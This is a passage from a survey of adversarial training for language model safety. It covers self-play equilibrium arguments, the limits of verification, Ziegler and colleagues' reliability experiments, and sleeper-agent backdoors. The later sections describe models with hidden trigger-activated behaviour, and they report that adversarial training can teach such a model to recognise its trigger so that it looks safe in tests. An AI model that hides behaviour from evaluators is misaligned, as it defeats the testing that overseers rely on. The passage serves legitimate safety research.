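Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for self-play. Suppose an unsafe reply earns the defender $-1$, a safe reply earns zero or more, and a refusal earns exactly zero. The attacker receives the opposite amount. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender replies safely to every prompt.

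Suppose the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt in equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's payoff to $-1$, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be $-1$. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing every prompt, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The argument holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that they do not prove convergence, and the hardness results for general min-max problems give no reason to expect it. The implemented game also rewards correct formatting and faithful rewriting, which the theorem does not cover unless one treats them as constraints on the players.

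The proof also assumes one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies. Suppose that a helpful, safe answer to some prompt earns the defender 1 and an unsafe one earns −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time averages zero. If the equilibrium payoff is also zero, the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt, and if it doesn't send it, the defender gains nothing by improving its reply. Random replies therefore allow equilibria in which some prompts get an unsafe answer half the time.

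The reward model also defines what counts as safe here. Liu and colleagues checked that their measured gains did not depend on a single judge by changing the classifier and using tests with fixed labels. These checks make the experiments more credible, but the theorem would still cover only what the chosen judge can detect.

### Why there are no certificates

No verifier gives useful guarantees for language models of this size. Verification failed on seven-layer image networks trained with PGD, and these language models have billions of weights and dozens of layers. The set of possible prompts is also far larger than a norm ball. Finally, "harmful reply" has no mathematical definition, so a verifier could at best prove that one classifier would accept every reply, and that classifier makes mistakes.

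Robustness claims for language models therefore rest on tests with attacks, often on few examples. If an attack fails on all 40 requests in a test, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

### Rare failures and hidden behaviours

Ziegler and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), went beyond stopping jailbreaks and aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. As a test case, they trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People then tried to write such continuations that the classifier would miss, at first unaided and later with software that helped them rewrite examples. A program also paraphrased examples that had already fooled the classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on the new examples and repeated the process.

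Accuracy on ordinary stories did not suffer, and contractors using the software took about 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. That is an improvement but still far from the goal, since a determined attacker could find a failure in under half an hour.

A harder case is a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such "sleeper agents", including some triggered by a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that the behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while keeping the behaviour.

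The training loop itself can cause this. If the attack never finds the true trigger but does find other prompts that happen to set off the behaviour, the model can reduce its loss by responding only to the trigger. The measured failure rate then falls while the worst case stays as bad as before. Casper and colleagues also found settings in which training on embedding or activation attacks, without the trigger, made a language model more susceptible to the trigger.

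Training with activation attacks can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without using its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones, left most of the behaviours in place and strengthened one. Adding activation attacks made all five models' replies to the keywords score much better for safety. For one keyword, the score was −7.0 at the start, −1.3 after ordinary training and 2.8 with the attacks.

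Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper agent problem, but their experiment used simpler backdoors, and the training included examples of roughly the kind of harm those backdoors caused. A developer who doesn't know what harm a backdoor would cause has no such examples. Even after training removes a backdoor, the tests cover only the triggers that the researchers know about.
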